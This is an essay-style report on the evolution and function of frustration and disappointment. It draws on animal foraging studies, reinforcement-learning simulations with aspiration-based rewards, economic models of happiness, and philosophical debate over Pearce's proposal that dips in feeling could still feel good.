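The ancestors of mammals developed several kinds of teeth, legs directly under the body, hair and larger brains. These changes suggest an active life that used a lot of energy. Such an animal would starve sooner if it waited at an empty feeding place, so it had more to gain from leaving quickly.

Fear is probably much older than frustration. Goldfish learn quickly to avoid danger, but they don't overshoot when a reward shrinks. Papini suggests that frustration evolved out of fear, when genes involved in fear took on a second role in foraging. This would explain why drugs that reduce anxiety also reduce contrast. If so, fear and frustration should involve many of the same genes, which researchers are only beginning to identify. Fossils can't show whether an animal was frustrated, so the energy argument, though plausible, is hard to test.

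Birds are a problem for this explanation. They also have high metabolic rates and fairly large brains, so they should need to leave empty places just as quickly. But pigeons, unlike rats, don't respond more vigorously after a missed reward. In one experiment, they pecked most at the time food usually came and did not peck harder when it failed to arrive. Papini and his colleagues suggest that birds, which forage mainly by sight, evolved a cognitive way of adjusting to loss instead of an emotional one. If so, birds are evidence that a hungry, active animal can manage without frustration.

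Long grief is another difficulty. In 2018 an orca off British Columbia carried her dead calf for up to 17 days and about 1,000 miles. An animal that detached quickly from what it had lost would not do this. Defenders reply that such cases are rare and attract attention, and that the same whale was later seen chasing salmon vigorously. But voles separated from their mates for four weeks also became anxious and showed signs of depression. Perhaps slow detachment makes sense for a lost companion, who might come back, but not for an empty food source.

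### Leaving a berry patch

A made-up example shows the value of leaving a patch early. An animal has found 10 berries on every visit to one patch, and it knows of another that always gives 5. One day the first patch is empty. Either the patch has dried up for good, or another animal ate the berries first and the patch will be full again next time.

A gradual learner with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers its estimate from 10 to 9 after one empty visit, then to 8.1 after a second. If the patch has dried up, its estimate falls below 5 only after seven empty visits, while an animal that quits abruptly leaves after one.

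The frustrated rat from the discussion of Amsel's theory corrects its estimate in the same gradual way, but also has an urge to avoid that moves halfway towards each shortfall. After one empty visit its urge to approach is 9 and its urge to avoid is 5. The difference is 4, so it leaves for the patch worth 5. Suppose the urge to avoid then halves with each visit elsewhere, so that the animal soon comes back to check. Over ten visits, counting the first empty one, the animals get these totals:

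| Rule | Patch has dried up | Empty once by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects a tenth of each error | 15 | 90 |
| Leaves for good after one empty visit | 45 | 45 |
| Corrects, with frustration that fades | 30 | 85 |

Quitting a patch for good after an empty visit beats gradual correction only if more than 60 per cent of empty visits mean the patch is dead. Frustration that fades beats gradual correction if more than 25 per cent do. Frustration is therefore most useful where losses tend to last, and fading makes it useful in a wider range of conditions.

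### Agents that are hard to satisfy

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, simulated agents that looked for food on a small grid with walls. The designer scored each agent by how much food it found, but the agent learned from a private reward with up to three parts:

private reward = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Here r is the actual reward, which is 1 at the food, −1 at a few poisoned squares and 0 elsewhere. Q is the agent's estimate for the action it took, and ρ (rho) is its aspiration level. The terms w₁, w₂ and w₃ weight the reward itself, the comparison with the agent's expectation and the comparison with its aspiration, respectively. People might take their aspirations from their neighbours, but these agents had no neighbours, and the designer set their aspiration level.

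The researchers tried 1,330 combinations of weights, along with many aspiration levels, and kept the best agent of each type. These are the average scores over 100 grids:

| World | Reward only | Expectation only | Aspiration only | Expectation and aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent lands on a random square after each meal | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
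| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| Larger grid, random square after each meal | Low | Low | 103 | 130 |

Aspiration helped everywhere because it made agents explore. In a corridor of four squares with food at the far end, an agent with an aspiration level of 0.95 gets a private reward of −0.95 on each empty square. The value of that square drops below zero, while squares the agent hasn't visited are still at zero, so it keeps moving until it finds the food, where it gets +0.05 and stays. The reward-only agent values all the empty squares at zero and wanders.

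Aspiration also helped agents abandon food that had moved. The discount factor was 0.99, so the reward-only agent values a reward of 1 on every step at 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. After the food disappears, the first visit lowers that estimate only to 99, even with a learning rate of 1, because the agent still expects the square to be worth nearly as much on the next step. The estimate takes 69 visits to halve. The agent with an aspiration of 0.95 values the same square at 5, and its estimate is below zero after six visits.

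On the larger grid, the agent with only an aspiration sometimes began to avoid the food, because eating sent it back to empty squares that it had come to value very negatively. Comparing outcomes with expectations prevented this, because a square that the agent expects to be terrible turns out better than expected.

The researchers seem to have tuned and scored the agents on the same grids, so types with more adjustable settings had more chances to score well. This might explain small gaps, such as 2,669 against 2,846, but not the large ones.

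### What happened to their happiness

Dubey and colleagues treat the private reward as the agent's happiness, though they acknowledge that this is simplistic. By this measure, the reward-only agent's happiness matched its success. The agent that compared rewards with its expectations was briefly happier when it first found food, then returned to a steady level, much like a person on the hedonic treadmill. The agent with an aspiration was unhappy at first and became happier once it had learned where the food was.

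The highest-scoring agents tended to be moderately unhappy. An agent with an aspiration of −0.1 would get +0.1 on every empty square, so it would probably never find the food. Aspirations that were too high made agents miserable and unsuccessful.

In a second set of simulations, agents chose 5,000 times among ten options with random rewards. When all ten were almost equally good, dissatisfied agents did no better than the others and were less happy. When the options kept changing, the agent that earned the most raised its aspiration by 0.005 on every step, from 1.5 to about 26.5, and became steadily less satisfied.

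### Happiness as a measuring instrument

The economists Rayo and Becker offer a different explanation for why feelings might depend on expectations. In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007), they treat happiness as an instrument for ranking options, shaped by evolution so that its owner chooses well. They assume that happiness has a highest and a lowest possible level, and that the individual can't notice very small differences in it.

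Suppose one spot yields 10 fruits on average and another yields 12, with a standard deviation of 2 in each. If happiness rises evenly from 0 at no fruit to 1 at 100 fruits, the spots differ by only 0.02 in average happiness, which a forager may not notice. If happiness instead jumps from 0 to 1 at 12 fruits, the better spot brings happiness half the time and the worse one 16 per cent of the time, a difference of 0.34. Rayo and Becker prove that, when the forager fails to notice only very small differences in happiness, the best design for happiness is a single jump at the amount that the best choice yields on average.

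The jump also has to move. If a good season raised both yields to about 60, a jump at 12 would make both spots feel perfect. When last season's harvest is the best guide to this season's, it becomes the standard, and the individual gets used to any lasting improvement. When good and bad seasons affect everyone, the neighbours' harvest becomes part of the standard too. Robson, Whitehead and Robalino (2022), in *Adaptive Cardinal Utility*, likewise derive a hedonic treadmill from a limited ability to make fine distinctions.

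In this model, an individual who always chooses perfectly has the lowest possible happiness half the time. But that level need not be unpleasant, because 0 and 1 are only labels for the two limits. The individual could rank the spots just as easily if happiness jumped from mildly pleasant to very pleasant, as long as the gap was as wide.

Rayo and Becker do include a neutral level in an appendix to a 2005 draft. The body works best at that level and less well above or below it. In one version, happiness minus the neutral level equals the outcome minus the expected outcome, so every shortfall feels worse than neutral. This is an argument for putting the neutral point at the expectation, since using both sides of neutral gives happiness a wider range. But it depends on the assumed harm from departing from neutral, and on evolution having no less harmful way to make small differences noticeable.

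Rayo and Becker also point out that without the limit on sensitivity, any happiness function that sometimes rises with output and never falls would lead to the same choices. An agent that could reliably tell 0.10 from 0.12, as a computer can, would not need a moving standard.

Robson and Samuelson (2010) suggest that evolution may also have separated the feelings that guide choices from the feelings that follow them, whose strength people tend to overestimate. A strong fear of disappointment might then guide an animal well even if the disappointment itself is mild.

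### Doing the same work without an aversive state

An animal that leaves the berry patch after three empty visits in a row gets 35 berries if the patch has dried up and 90 if it was empty once by chance. It does better than the frustrated animal in both cases, and it only needs to count consecutive empty visits.

Counting consecutive empty visits works because long runs of bad luck are rare. Suppose a healthy patch is empty on one visit in ten, and on each visit there is a 1 in 100 chance that it has just dried up for good. The probability that it has dried up is 9 per cent after one empty visit, 53 per cent after two in a row and 92 per cent after three. A learner that kept track of this probability would detect the change without an urge to escape.

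Another substitute is to learn faster after repeated shortfalls. If the learning rate doubles with each shortfall, from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.4, the estimate falls from 10 to 9, 7.2 and 4.3, and the animal leaves after three visits. But faster learning isn't always enough. Dubey and colleagues let their agents raise the learning rate in proportion to the size of the error, and the reward-only agent still did worst when the food moved. That agent based its estimate of 100 on its own expectations about the next step, so the error at the empty square was at most about 1. A learner with a map of its world could recalculate the square's value as soon as it knew the food had gone, but Dubey and colleagues deliberately left such learners out of their simulations.

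An animal can also leave an option because another one attracts it. In the simulations with ten options, a standard method called UCB adds a bonus to options that the agent hasn't tried much. In a stable world where one option was clearly best, UCB earned about 4,876, against 4,796 for the best dissatisfied agent and 4,384 for the reward-only agent. The dissatisfied agents did better after a sudden change, but this was a weak test because standard UCB is designed for a world that stays the same.

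In the berry example, a bonus of 3 for trying the other patch would make the animal switch after three empty visits instead of seven. If the new patch gave only 5, the animal would go back, because it would still value the first patch at about 7.3, and would waste four more visits there. If the new patch gave 8, it would stay. The bonus therefore helps only when the alternative is good enough, whereas frustration can make an animal leave even when it knows of nothing better.

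High starting estimates can produce the same choices as a fixed aspiration. The earlier point about adding a constant to every reward applies to Dubey and colleagues' agents, because their task has no end state. An agent with a fixed aspiration of 0.95 and estimates that start at 0 makes exactly the same choices as a reward-only agent whose estimates all start at 0.95/(1 − 0.99) = 95. The first agent has a private reward of −0.95 on every empty square, while the second has a negative reward only when it steps on poison. A fixed aspiration alone can therefore be reduced to optimistic starting estimates, although Dubey and colleagues report that comparison can't be. Their claim may be true of agents whose aspirations change or who also compare rewards with expectations.

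The unhappiness in these simulations was unnecessary if happiness is the private reward. But if happiness is the prediction error, as Daswani and Leike propose, the two agents are equally unhappy because their errors are identical. The simulations don't show which definition is right, and they give no reason to think that either agent feels anything.

Frustration may still have evolved for good reason, since an animal that already had fear could adapt it more easily than develop a new way of tracking probabilities. But frustration is useful only when a loss is large enough to make leaving worthwhile. If the berry patch drops from 10 to 6 and the alternative gives 5, the frustrated rat should stay, and it does, because its combined urge falls only to about 5.5. But if the alternative gave 5.8, the rat would leave a patch worth 6 for a worse one, and a plain correction would have served it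 better.

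## Can a dip still feel good?

A shortfall can probably make a moment less good without making it feel bad. The main argument against this equates feeling with the prediction error. That would imply that a fully expected pleasure feels like nothing, which few people would accept. It is less clear whether every dip in a mind's lifetime could still feel good. Some people may come fairly close, but there is little evidence about them.

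### Pearce's gradients of bliss

The third premise of the argument is that a shortfall feels bad even when the outcome was good. The philosopher David Pearce denies that it has to. He wants to use genetic engineering to replace suffering in all sentient life with "information-sensitive gradients of bliss". On his website, HedWeb (2026), he compares this to lovemaking, which has peaks and dips but is pleasurable throughout. He thinks the rest of life could be like that.

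Suppose a person's feelings now range from −10 to +10, with neutral at 0, and a redesigned person's feelings range from +20 to +40. When the redesigned person touches a hot stove, their feeling drops from 35 to 21, and they pull their hand away. The drop carries the same information as a drop from 5 to −9 does now. The worst moment of the new life is better than the best moment of the old one, which Pearce considers possible.

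He accepts that dips would be less satisfactory than peaks in the sense of being less sublime. But he thinks our successors may be physiologically unable to feel dissatisfied, and may have only a "functional analogue" of dissatisfaction. In this report's terms, they would have negative prediction errors and act on them, but the errors wouldn't feel bad.

Elsewhere on HedWeb, Pearce writes that negative utilitarians like him, who give moral priority to ending suffering, want to eliminate disappointment and even the faintest regret. So he is claiming that a mind could respond to a shortfall without disappointment, not that disappointment could be pleasant.

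Pearce doesn't propose constant bliss, because feelings that never varied couldn't guide anyone. Something else would then have to guide people, and he suggests AI without feelings.

### If feeling is the prediction error

Pearce's dips are impossible if valence simply is the prediction error. Someone who expects 40 and gets 35 has an error of −5, so the moment feels bad by definition. Improving every outcome doesn't help, because expectations rise too.

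Daswani and Leike define happiness as the temporal-difference error. They wanted a definition that does not depend on the scale of the rewards, uses only information the agent has, makes happiness comparable between agents, and matches what people report. Reward itself fails the first of these requirements, since a constant added to every reward would count as extra happiness.

The prediction error only partly meets the requirements. If every reward doubles, the errors also double once the agent has adjusted, so their size is of little use for comparing agents. But their sign stays the same, so a shortfall still counts as unhappiness however much an engineer raises the rewards. This is why the definition threatens Pearce's proposal.

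However, Daswani and Leike distinguish happiness from pleasure, which they equate with reward. An agent that expects 10 and gets 6 therefore has a pleasure of 6 and a happiness of −4 at the same time. Pearce could accept both numbers and reply that the agent feels the 6, not the −4. Daswani and Leike can't rule this out, because they leave consciousness aside.

Hyvärinen also treats frustration as a prediction error, but counts only the shortfalls. He points out that rewards are rare, so most frustration comes from a fall in predicted reward, as with the cleaning robot at the locked door. The agent needn't have made a mistake, because new information alone can lower a good forecast.

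Even if frustration is the main cause of suffering, as Hyvärinen assumes, it could occur without causing suffering. A small frustration may have no noticeable effect, and something else may block the effect of a large one. Pearce could accept that frustration now makes people suffer and still hope that genetic changes would stop it from doing so.

### Pleasure as a sense

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder ties feeling to change much more closely. In *Pleasure, Displeasure, and Representation* (2001), he treats pleasure as a kind of perception. On his theory, pleasure represents a rise in how well a person's desires are satisfied overall, as vision represents shapes and colours, and displeasure represents a fall. He thinks the two differ only in lying at opposite ends of one scale, as feelings of warmth and cold do.

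A rise or fall needs a starting level. Schroeder doesn't claim to know what sets it, but he suspects that it is an average over the past, leaving out both the very recent and the distant past. This makes a large difference to Pearce's proposal. Suppose someone whose evenings are usually worth 0 has a wonderful one worth 30, with a dip to 20. Someone else has evenings that vary between 20 and 30 all their life, averaging 25, and also dips from 30 to 20:

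| What the feeling follows | Dip to 20 on a rare evening | Dip to 20 in a life between 20 and 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The error, if the person expected 30 | −10 | −10 |
| The level compared with a long-run average | +20 | −5 |
| The level compared with a fixed neutral point | +20 | +20 |

On Schroeder's view, dips can feel good on a rare evening, but not over a lifetime of such evenings, because the average would rise to match. Pearce's lovemaking example therefore counts against the view that feeling is the momentary prediction error, but not against Schroeder's view. Schroeder can say that the dips feel good only because the rest of life is duller.

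Schroeder's book *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) uses a different starting level, the person's prior expectation. The two versions give different results for the reward that rose to 150 and then stopped. If the person expected 151, this is slightly unpleasant on the book's version but pleasant on the earlier one, because 150 is above the past average.

### Pleasures that arrive as expected

Leonard Katz, reviewing *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects to the theory that all pleasure represents an increase over what the person expected. He argues that some pleasures are fully expected, and that people can be in a pleasantly relaxed mood when nothing in particular has improved.

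Katz also doubts that the brain's dopamine signal represents satisfied desire, as Schroeder's theory requires. Schroeder thinks dopamine normally triggers pleasure in a part of the anterior cingulate cortex. But dopamine cells also respond to novelty and uncertainty, and 14 per cent of those in the midbrain fire in response to unpleasant events such as pain, at least when the animal has some prospect of controlling them. Katz thinks that, as far as anyone can tell, the signal represents opportunity or challenge more than satisfied desire.

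Schroeder's theory is easier to defend against another objection, that people in a joyful mood aren't usually thinking about their desires. In another review of *Three Faces of Desire*, Behme replies that someone can be aware of water without knowing that it is H₂O, and could likewise be aware of a rise in desire satisfaction and know it only as joy. But this reply doesn't help the theory explain a relaxed mood in which desire satisfaction hasn't risen.

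The problem is worse if valence is the prediction error alone. An agent that knows its world has an average error of zero. If that world is also perfectly predictable, the error is always zero, so the agent would feel neutral whether it lived in a paradise or a torture chamber. But a headache that comes every Monday still hurts, even though it is expected. The 2016 blog post *Do reinforcement learning systems feel pain or pleasure?* makes the related point that pleasure and pain don't depend strongly on expectations.

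Daswani and Leike give the example of Mary, who gets a free drink on a plane just before the engines fail. They then suppose that she had expected the crash all along. The news of the engine failure now hardly lowers her expectations, so by their definition she is happy about the drink. She might well be glad of it, but it is hard to believe that she feels good on the whole, and Pearce's critics need a theory of how people feel on the whole.

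Cheerful people are another difficulty. Daswani and Leike trace happiness to luck and pessimism, where pessimism means expecting too little from the world. Luck averages out over time, so on this account a person who feels good for decades must have underestimated their life throughout. The most cheerful people would then be the most persistent pessimists.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* counts a cheerful temperament or a good mood as a kind of pleasure. This counts against a reply an error theorist could make, that a good mood isn't valence at all. According to the entry, people overlook this kind of pleasure because striking episodes draw their attention. It adds that this background feeling, together with the small movements around it, seems to matter much more to the quality of a life than the episodes do.

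Daswani and Leike concede a lot when they suggest that brain chemistry may set people's baselines. If chemistry can add 5 to everyone's feelings, an error of −4 feels like +1, and Pearce's proposal only requires adding enough. The definition rules out good dips only if nothing other than expectation sets the baseline.

### Does pleasure need contrast?

Even if feelings aren't prediction errors, a very good life might stop feeling good once it became normal. People argue for this in at least three ways.

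One argument is that happiness would mean nothing without its opposite. HedWeb's *Happiness Becomes You* quotes Pearce's reply that some people live with depression or physical pain all their lives and are never happy, and that it would be cruel to pretend they don't really suffer. If people can suffer without happiness for contrast, they can presumably also be happy without suffering.

People with lifelong depression have better and worse days. If feeling depended only on contrast, their better days should feel good, but many of them would say those days are only less bad. Pearce proposes the reverse, a life in which even the worse days feel good, though less so than the others. The depression example supports this possibility but doesn't prove it, because pleasure and pain may not mirror each other.

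The philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer held a more radical view. According to a summary quoted by Knutsson, he thought that pleasure is only relief from pain, and that people mistake the neutral state for a good one because it is so much better than the pain before it. If he was right, no state is better than neutral, so Pearce's gradients could not exist.

Some pleasures fit Schopenhauer's account, such as taking off a tight shoe. Others don't seem to, since a person who catches a pleasant smell in the street needn't have been in any discomfort beforehand. Schopenhauer could insist that the person had an unnoticed craving, but then it is hard to see what evidence could count against his account.

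The most scientific form of the contrast argument is that people adapt until whatever is usual feels neutral. Brickman and Campbell's original treadmill theory and Schroeder's long-run average both imply this. But in the adaptation studies described earlier, people mostly returned to a level above neutral, so adaptation can bring someone back to feeling fairly good. Pearce wants to raise that level while leaving adaptation in place.

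*The Hedonic Treadmill and Set-Point Theory in David Pearce's Abolitionist Project*, an online essay, argues that this plan puts Pearce in a delicate position. He needs adaptation to be strong enough that better circumstances can't make people permanently happy, since otherwise genetic changes would be unnecessary. He also needs people's baseline level of happiness to be changeable. Both can be true, just as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature but can be set higher. But nobody knows how far the baseline can be moved.

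Pearce also cites rats that can stimulate their own brains through an electrode. The rats prefer this to food, sleep and sex, and never seem to tire of it. He takes this to show that pleasure needs no contrast. This is weak evidence because seeking the stimulation shows that a rat wants it, not that it enjoys it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge argues that the brain's signals for wanting can occur without pleasure.

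A human case is slightly better evidence, since the person could describe the feeling. HedWeb quotes a 2022 report in which doctors induced an ecstatic state by electrically stimulating a patient's dorsal anterior insula, part of the brain region that responds when expected rewards don't come. The patient's circumstances hadn't improved, but the patient still went from an ordinary state to an ecstatic one, so there was a contrast. A brief stimulation also can't show whether the ecstasy would last.

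### A good meal instead of a superb one

Suppose a diner expects a superb dish worth 10. The waiter says it has run out, and the diner orders a good dish worth 6. Ignoring discounting, the prediction error is −4 when the waiter speaks. It is 0 when the dish arrives, if the dish is as good as the diner now expects.

If valence is the prediction error, the diner feels bad at the news and then feels nothing while eating a good dinner. It is plausible that the news feels bad, but not that the dinner feels like nothing. A defender of this view could say that every mouthful is a small surprise, but if the diner knows the dish well, these surprises average zero, so the unpleasant mouthfuls must cancel the pleasant ones.

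A theory with a fixed neutral point easily explains why the diner enjoys the dinner, because the food is good. It doesn't settle how the news feels. The diner might be briefly annoyed, below neutral, or might be enjoying the evening so much that the news only makes it a little less pleasant. Both happen to real diners, so the thought experiment can't show that the dip must feel good. It does show that a person can enjoy a meal while being aware of a shortfall throughout.

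Eating bread is a cleaner test because its pleasures change predictably. In *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, Moen describes someone for whom the first four slices are pleasurable, the fifth and sixth are neutral, and anything past the seventh is painful. Someone who often eats this much bread will know what to expect from each slice, so every prediction error is zero. If feelings depended only on prediction errors, the eighth slice would feel no worse than the first.

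### Two agents with the same choices

Suppose two agents, Low and High, face the same three situations. Low's feelings in them are −2, 0 and +2. High's are 5 higher, at +3, +5 and +7. Both prefer the third situation to the second and the second to the first, so they make the same choices and learn the same things. But only Low ever suffers. If an agent like High is possible, dips that still feel good can guide choices and learning as well as dips that feel bad.

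In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, Tomasik (2014) asks what distinguishes pleasure from pain if a shift like this leaves behaviour unchanged. He considers the possibility that the zero point is where he would be indifferent between having an experience and having none.

Under this proposal, the two agents should choose differently if each is offered dreamless sleep, which feels like nothing, in place of its worst situation. Low should accept, because 0 is better than −2, and High should refuse, because +3 is better than 0. So they would make the same choices only as long as neither was offered an option that feels like nothing.

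The test is hard to apply. An animal that leaves for an empty room shows only that it prefers the room, which may not be neutral. People's choices are unreliable evidence too, since someone may endure a miserable hour for the sake of later ones, or stay alive because of an inherited fear of death. The test requires a choice about one experience by itself, and few real choices are like that.

Now suppose High also chooses sleep whenever Low does. If the preference for sleep sets the zero point of feeling, High's worst situation was bad after all, and the claim that it felt like +3 was false. If feelings have their own zero point, High is choosing to miss something pleasant and could give no reason for doing so. Both answers are uncomfortable, but the second seems possible only if a feeling can be good even when the agent that has it has no tendency to want it.

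On Daswani and Leike's definition, Low and High are equally happy because their errors are identical. They suggest that High may seem better off because one agent can judge another's life by its own expectations, as people do when they imagine being in someone else's position. If Low imagines receiving High's rewards, it sees a gain of 5 that High would not notice. Two agents can even each believe that the other is happier.

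This is the best reason to distrust the case, since anyone who imagines becoming High imagines starting from somewhere worse. But it works only against a shift in rewards, and the case stipulates a shift in feelings. Anyone who says feelings can't be shifted is assuming that they depend on expectation alone, which is the claim in dispute.

The shift is also suspicious if it changes only the numbers. Lenhart Schubert, a computer scientist, objects that a robot with a constant added to its rewards would still yell for help when injured, so the change would not seem to have removed its pain. A programmer could even add 5 to every error and subtract it again before the program used it. An error of −4 would briefly be stored as +1, but that would be no reason to conclude that the program felt better.

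So if High is possible, it must differ from Low in more than a number. In a brain, that could be a physical difference, such as which cells are active or how the body reacts. Pearce has this kind of change in mind, and he doesn't believe digital computers can have feelings. *Qualia Optimization* (2025) takes more seriously the idea that an AI system might have similar experiences if its algorithms mirrored the mechanisms behind human pain or pleasure. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* applies a stricter test. If a mechanism could also run in an artificial system with no independent evidence of experience, it is evidence of information processing but not enough to show feeling. Prediction errors fail that test, since short programs compute them.

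### Does steering need a bad state?

Pleasure can fall enough to change behavior and still feel good, because a creature that always moves from worse to better needs to know only which option is better. A person eating bread can stop after the fourth slice because a walk has become more appealing than a fifth, even though the bread is still pleasant.

But there are some reasons to think bad feelings do more than a dip in pleasure could. A creature that could feel both good and bad would have a wider range of feelings, and so could notice smaller differences between outcomes, as in Rayo and Becker's model. Pearce could reply that a range from +20 to +40 is as wide as one from −10 to +10. That reply works only if brains can sustain such a range, and perhaps they can't, if very strong pleasure crowds out everything else.

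Urgency is a more serious worry. Pain interrupts whatever a person is doing, and a fall from 35 to 21 might not do the same if 21 were still better than anything we have ever felt. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves without noticing, but they lack the signal altogether, whereas Pearce wants to keep it and change how it feels. A better comparison would be someone who noticed every injury at once and didn't mind it. Schroeder's paper mentions patients who still felt pain after frontal lobotomies but found it less aversive. They also had less drive to seek relief, as we would expect if people act on pain because they mind it.

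That evidence comes from patients with damaged brains. The operation may have reduced their drive in general, in which case the evidence doesn't show that the unpleasantness motivated them. Still, it shows that engineers couldn't remove the bad feeling and assume that the behaviour would remain. They would have to make sure that a large drop in pleasure still moved the person to act.

Frustration can also make an animal leave a place when it knows of nowhere better. A mind without bad states could do this too, if it expected unfamiliar places to be good. But some of those places would turn out worse than it expected, so this is reassuring only if we reject the view that feelings are prediction errors.

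### People with very high baselines

Some people may already live partly as Pearce proposes. He writes on HedWeb about "extreme hyperthymics", people whose mood is always unusually high, and says a few have come forward. The best known is Jo Cameron, whose genetic mutations leave her unable to feel pain or anxiety, according to an article he links to. Pearce adds that people like her may go undiscovered because they think their usual mood is normal.

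This detail can support either side. They may feel wonderful and not realise that others don't. Or their usual mood may have become neutral for them, as the contrast argument predicts, and they may differ from other people mainly in having fewer bad moments. People can call a mood normal even if it feels good, but an outsider's impression that it must feel wonderful isn't evidence that it does.

The psychologist Robert Cummins has looked at ordinary people's baselines. According to the online essay on Pearce, he finds that people's set points for wellbeing lie between 71 and 90 on a scale from 0 to 100, and that each person normally moves within a band of 18 to 20 points. Someone with a set point of 80 would then stay between about 70 and 90. Even someone at 71 would stay above 60, well clear of the midpoint. (The essay's writer had an AI system's help, so these figures deserve checking against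 Cummins's papers.)

These ratings measure general wellbeing, which changes more slowly than feelings do. In Rutledge's scanner experiment, an ordinary drop of about 17 points could take someone below the midpoint. The same drop from 80 would reach only 63. With a high baseline, many dips that would otherwise feel bad could therefore still feel good, even if the person reacted just as strongly. But Cummins also finds that severe troubles can overwhelm whatever keeps people near their set points, so a high baseline doesn't rule out feeling bad.

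Researchers could test Pearce's idea more directly by giving people with very high baselines the gambles in which they win $8 but could have won $32. They would need to ask these people how the win felt, what feeling they consider neutral, and whether they would rather have skipped that moment. They would also need to check that these people adjusted their later choices as quickly as others do. If someone did so and never felt worse than neutral, they would have learned from a dip without being hurt by it.
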